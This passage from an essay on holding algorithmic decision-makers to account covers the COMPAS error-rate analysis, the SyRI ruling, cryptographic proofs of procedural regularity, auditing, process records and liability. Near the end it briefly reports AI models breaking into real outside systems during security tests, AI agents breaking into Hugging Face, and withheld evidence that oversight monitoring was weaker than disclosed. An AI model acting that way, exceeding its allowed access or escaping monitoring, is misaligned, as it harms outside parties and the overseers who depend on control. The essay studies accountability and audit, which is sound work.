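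The differences from Robodebt have little to do with how well people understood the calculation. The students all got their results on the same morning, their parents and teachers supported them, and universities were about to allocate places. Ministers could also give them what they wanted immediately by going back to the teachers' grades. Robodebt's letters went out over several years, often to people with little money and no lawyer, and each person had to dispute their own debt with the department demanding it.

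## Whether decision-makers can be held to account without seeing inside the model

Students in England could see that they had lost a university place because of Ofqual's model, even if they didn't know how it worked. A forum may also learn enough from a model's results to demand an answer from the people who use it. If so, Busuioc goes too far in saying that forums must understand the models behind high-stakes decisions, though forums would still need some information.

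### Comparing scores with arrests

The best-known investigation of this kind is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS. Northpointe kept COMPAS's calculations secret, so the reporters compared people's scores with what those people did next. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial.

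The reporters matched these people to about 80,000 criminal records by name and date of birth, then looked for new arrests within two years. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. They had two years of information on 7,214 defendants. The table gives the results for black and white defendants, counting medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk".

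| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those not rearrested who were labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested who were labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

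ProPublica accused the tool of bias because of its error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe defended the tool on the grounds that its labels were similarly reliable for both groups.

Much of the gap in error rates follows from a difference in rearrest rates, which were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The share of people wrongly labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested, equals:

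p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

Here p is the group's rearrest rate, v is how often the higher-risk label is right, and s is the share of rearrested people who had that label. For black defendants, this gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45 per cent. With the same v and s, the result for white defendants would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27 per cent. The gap would still have been 17 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found.

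This arithmetic does not show that COMPAS was fair, because rearrest rates depend partly on where police look for crime. Busuioc warns that extra patrols in an area lead to more arrests there, which then seem to confirm that the area is dangerous.

ProPublica released its data, so other researchers could check its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. This mistake inflated the rearrest rates and made the higher-risk label look more reliable than it was, but it did not affect the error rates behind the charge of bias.

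The comparison could not show what caused the disparity. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula included factors such as education and employment, but ProPublica reported that the company would not share the specific calculations. The method also needs known outcomes. Reporters could find out whether released defendants were arrested again, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

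Even so, ProPublica drew a response and had a modest effect without seeing the formula. Northpointe published a defence of its tool. Two months after ProPublica's analysis appeared, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited it in Loomis's case and required reports that include COMPAS scores to carry a warning about race.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. It refused to reveal the risk model, even to the District Court of The Hague, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020, the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

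The court held the government to account even though its model stayed secret, which refutes the claim that a forum must always be able to follow a model's inner workings to do so. But Busuioc could welcome the ruling, because the court treated the secrecy as part of what the government did wrong.

### Proving that a lender followed its rule

Publishing a formula does not prove that the lender used it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for organisations to prove that they applied a rule, even if the rule must stay secret. The paper argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

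The method relies on two tools from cryptography. One is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender combines a file with a secret random key, calculates a short string of characters from them, and publishes the string, which does not reveal the file. To open the commitment later, the lender hands over the file and the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In practice, no one can find a different file that would pass this check.

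A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In one of Kroll and colleagues' examples, two millionaires agree that the richer one will pay for lunch. They can use the proof to find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has.

In the loan example, the lender would combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before accepting applications, it publishes commitment A to its formula and pass mark.
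2. When it decides an application, it publishes commitment B to the applicant's data and commitment C to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments and check that everything matches.

The applicant in the listed district and the neighbour across the boundary could confirm that the lender had used the same commitment A for both, and therefore the same rule. The lender could not invent a more respectable rule after a complaint. A regulator would also know whether the lender had given it the model that made the decisions.

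Without the proof in step 3, a dishonest lender could publish a meaningless string and later claim to have lost the key. A court could punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing rule, but it would not know what the lender had done.

A lender can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different. The lender with the district deduction could not prove the same about addresses, because it would be false. Its failure to do so might make a regulator suspicious, but only if the regulator had thought to ask for a proof.

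None of this shows that the rule is good. The lender could commit to the district deduction, apply it perfectly and prove that it had done so. Kroll and colleagues call the property they can prove "procedural regularity", and accept that justifying the rule is a separate task. The proof also does not show that the data are right. If a clerk had typed 2 years at an address instead of 22, the proof would still confirm that the lender had applied its rule correctly to the number entered. The lender could help the applicant find such errors by opening commitment B to them, since it contains only their own data.

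### A lottery and secret surveillance

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the lottery the US State Department uses to award about 50,000 residence visas a year. The department announced incorrect results for the 2012 fiscal year because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the government chooses the winners, and winners risk reprisals from people who think they secretly helped the United States.

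Full disclosure would not remove these suspicions. Applicants do not want the department to publish their names, and the software draws new random numbers each time, so nobody can repeat the lottery to check it. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to its code and its list of applications, and generate the random numbers from a starting value it could not control, such as one drawn partly at a public ceremony. An overseer could then rerun the lottery exactly. Proving that the department had not added fake applicants would be harder.

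The lottery suits this method unusually well because the law already sets the rule and the main question is whether officials followed it, whereas people who contest a credit decision may object to the rule itself. The method also covers only what the software does, so when a judge uses a COMPAS score, a court could prove how the software produced the score but not how the judge interpreted it.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to surveillance orders, where telling the target would ruin the investigation. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove that those actions were consistent with one another. The public would see only overall statistics. This could give the public some assurance even though the person under surveillance cannot receive an explanation.

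Organisations have to build these tools into a system from the start, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the tools can be inefficient for some applications. They also cannot replace statistics or explanations, which serve different purposes.

Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues compare the three approaches in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). Proofs work best when people can state exactly what a system should do, as with the visa lottery. Statistics are useful when people can measure the results and are willing to judge a system by its performance across many cases. Explanations help most when people can't specify in advance everything that might go wrong. For example, neither proofs nor statistics would reveal that the lender ignored the applicant's ten years of rent payments, because the lender followed its rule and one bad refusal would hardly change its error rate.

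### Answering to auditors

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) distinguishes direct from indirect accountability to the public. A public body is directly accountable when it gives citizens the information they need to judge it. It is indirectly accountable when it answers to auditors under laws made by citizens' representatives. Companies already submit their financial accounts to auditors in this way, though Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that the system sometimes fails spectacularly.

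They argue that auditors need a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Someone, not necessarily the auditor, must be able to impose sanctions, and the auditors must answer for their own work. Loi and Spielkamp examined 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector. They found that some called for something like auditing, but that the auditors' rights needed to be much clearer.

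Loi and Spielkamp also think accountability matters even when it does not improve decisions. They imagine a software company whose chief executive has better principles than the government and builds them into software for public agencies. People are better off, but they no longer govern themselves, because a company they cannot hold to account is setting policy. Audits required by law can protect citizens' control over such software. This argument applies less easily to a private lender, which does not govern anyone.

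*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only try different inputs and see a model's outputs will miss important failures. Auditors with access to the model's weights and internal calculations can search more effectively for inputs that make it fail. They can also retrain it slightly to bring out harmful abilities that ordinary tests do not reveal. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results help them decide where to look.

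Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about testing software from the outside. They cite an experiment in which changing a user's gender affected which advertisements the user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. The researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the effect would occur elsewhere.

This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model, but not for requiring the model to be simple enough for people to understand. Software can use a very large network's weights to find inputs that make the network fail, even if nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. Busuioc's objection to secrecy is therefore stronger than her objection to complexity when the forum is a well-equipped auditor.

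### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the AI company Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. These reviews concern how the company manages dangerous technology, not decisions about individuals, but they show how much an auditor's access can matter.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples withheld from the public version of the risk report led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the risk report "far from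 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Someone who read only the public version could easily have thought too highly of the monitoring. The reviewers discovered the problem from Anthropic's internal report alone, without looking inside a model, but they needed a fuller account of what the company had observed than the public version gave.

The reviewers did not have the independence that Loi and Spielkamp want for auditors, because Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication, although it did neither. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

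Under these terms, the public still has to rely on the auditor. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. For a separate review of the risk of sabotage by one model, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

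Preparing for an auditor can expose problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case.

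But METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to do anything. Loi and Spielkamp think voluntary audits can create accountability only if a company's reputation depends on how well it controls its systems. If customers do not care what an auditor finds, a company can ignore a bad review.

### Records of the whole process

A forum that cannot understand how a model works can still examine the conduct of the people who bought, built and used it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh propose that organisations keep records of every stage, from deciding to commission a system to investigating complaints. They take the idea from administrative law, where courts often review how a public body reached a decision without remaking it.

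In the loan example, these records might show who proposed the district deduction, what evidence they had, whether anyone checked its effect on different ethnic groups, and how often staff overrode the model. Even a perfect explanation of one applicant's score would include none of this. In the Robodebt scandal, the most useful document was legal advice rather than a description of the calculation.

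An organisation could leave embarrassing facts out of its records or rewrite the records later. Publishing a commitment to each record when staff create it would make later changes detectable, but would not ensure that the original record was honest or complete. A forum would need other evidence to check that, such as testimony from employees.

### Liability for results

Courts can sometimes hold an organisation responsible for harm without examining how its system produced a decision. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must compensate anyone injured by it, even if the maker was careful. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone made a bad decision.

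A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume that there was one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company then has to disprove it, so the company bears the burden of understanding the software. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone wrongly refused a loan could not use it to claim for the lost loan.

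American employment law provides a closer model. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass general tests for better jobs, which excluded black workers at a much higher rate. The company lost in the Supreme Court because it could not show that these requirements were related to the work. The court did not have to find that the company meant to discriminate.

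An employer that uses a black box to select people could face the same demand for a justification. It might satisfy a court with evidence that the scores predict good work, without explaining how the model calculates them. If that evidence fell short, the model's secrecy or complexity would be no defence. The rule gives employers a reason to choose models they can justify. But applicants first need evidence of unequal results, which New York's disclosure law has largely failed to provide.

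In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is pending, and California has yet to prove its allegations.

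To decide whether the attack was foreseeable, a court would have to consider what OpenAI knew about its agents and which precautions it took. It could learn this from internal messages, earlier test results and expert witnesses, even if nobody could explain why each agent acted as it did. The court might therefore need little information about the inside of the model, though it would need a great deal about the company.

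Liability is less useful when people cannot tell that they have been wronged. A break-in leaves evidence, but an applicant whom a lender wrongly refused looks much like one it rightly refused. Compensation is also a poor remedy for someone who has spent years in prison because of a mistaken score.

### Who needs the reasons for one decision

Busuioc argues that safeguards such as audits and testing "alone fail to address the key issue at stake" because they do not give the reasons for the decision in a particular person's case.

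ProPublica's results illustrate her point. A black defendant in Broward County could learn from them that COMPAS often gave higher-risk labels to black people who did not reoffend, but not whether his own label was a mistake. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and error rates would not help him find out whether his was.

But many forums do not judge individual cases. A parliament deciding whether to allow a risk tool needs to know the tool's purpose, legal basis and error rate. A regulator looking for discrimination needs results for whole groups and the power to run its own tests. Explanations of individual decisions might mislead it if they came only from people who complained. Kroll and colleagues note that people who check the decisions made about them cannot be relied on to expose departures from the rule that favour them. If a lender secretly approved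 its managers' friends, those friends would have no reason to object.

The affected person needs reasons to contest a decision, and a court or tribunal needs them to review it. But a court deciding only whether a whole scheme is lawful may not need them, as the ruling on SyRI shows.

Even in an individual case, the reasons need not always come from the model. An official could decide an application for benefits again from the original documents, without seeing the score, and write down the grounds. The applicant could then contest those grounds without anyone having to understand the model. This would be expensive if many people asked for it, and it would not help someone seeking compensation for the first decision. The official would also have to be free to disagree with the model, or the new reasons might only justify a decision the score had already settled.

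A fresh decision is much harder when a prediction is the main evidence. If a judge's only reason to consider a defendant dangerous is a high COMPAS score, the judge cannot justify that view without COMPAS. Busuioc's demand is then hard to avoid. Someone has to explain the score well enough for the defendant to challenge it, or the judge should not rely on it. Wisconsin partly meets this demand by requiring judges to identify other factors that support a sentence, but it still allows them to consider a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain.
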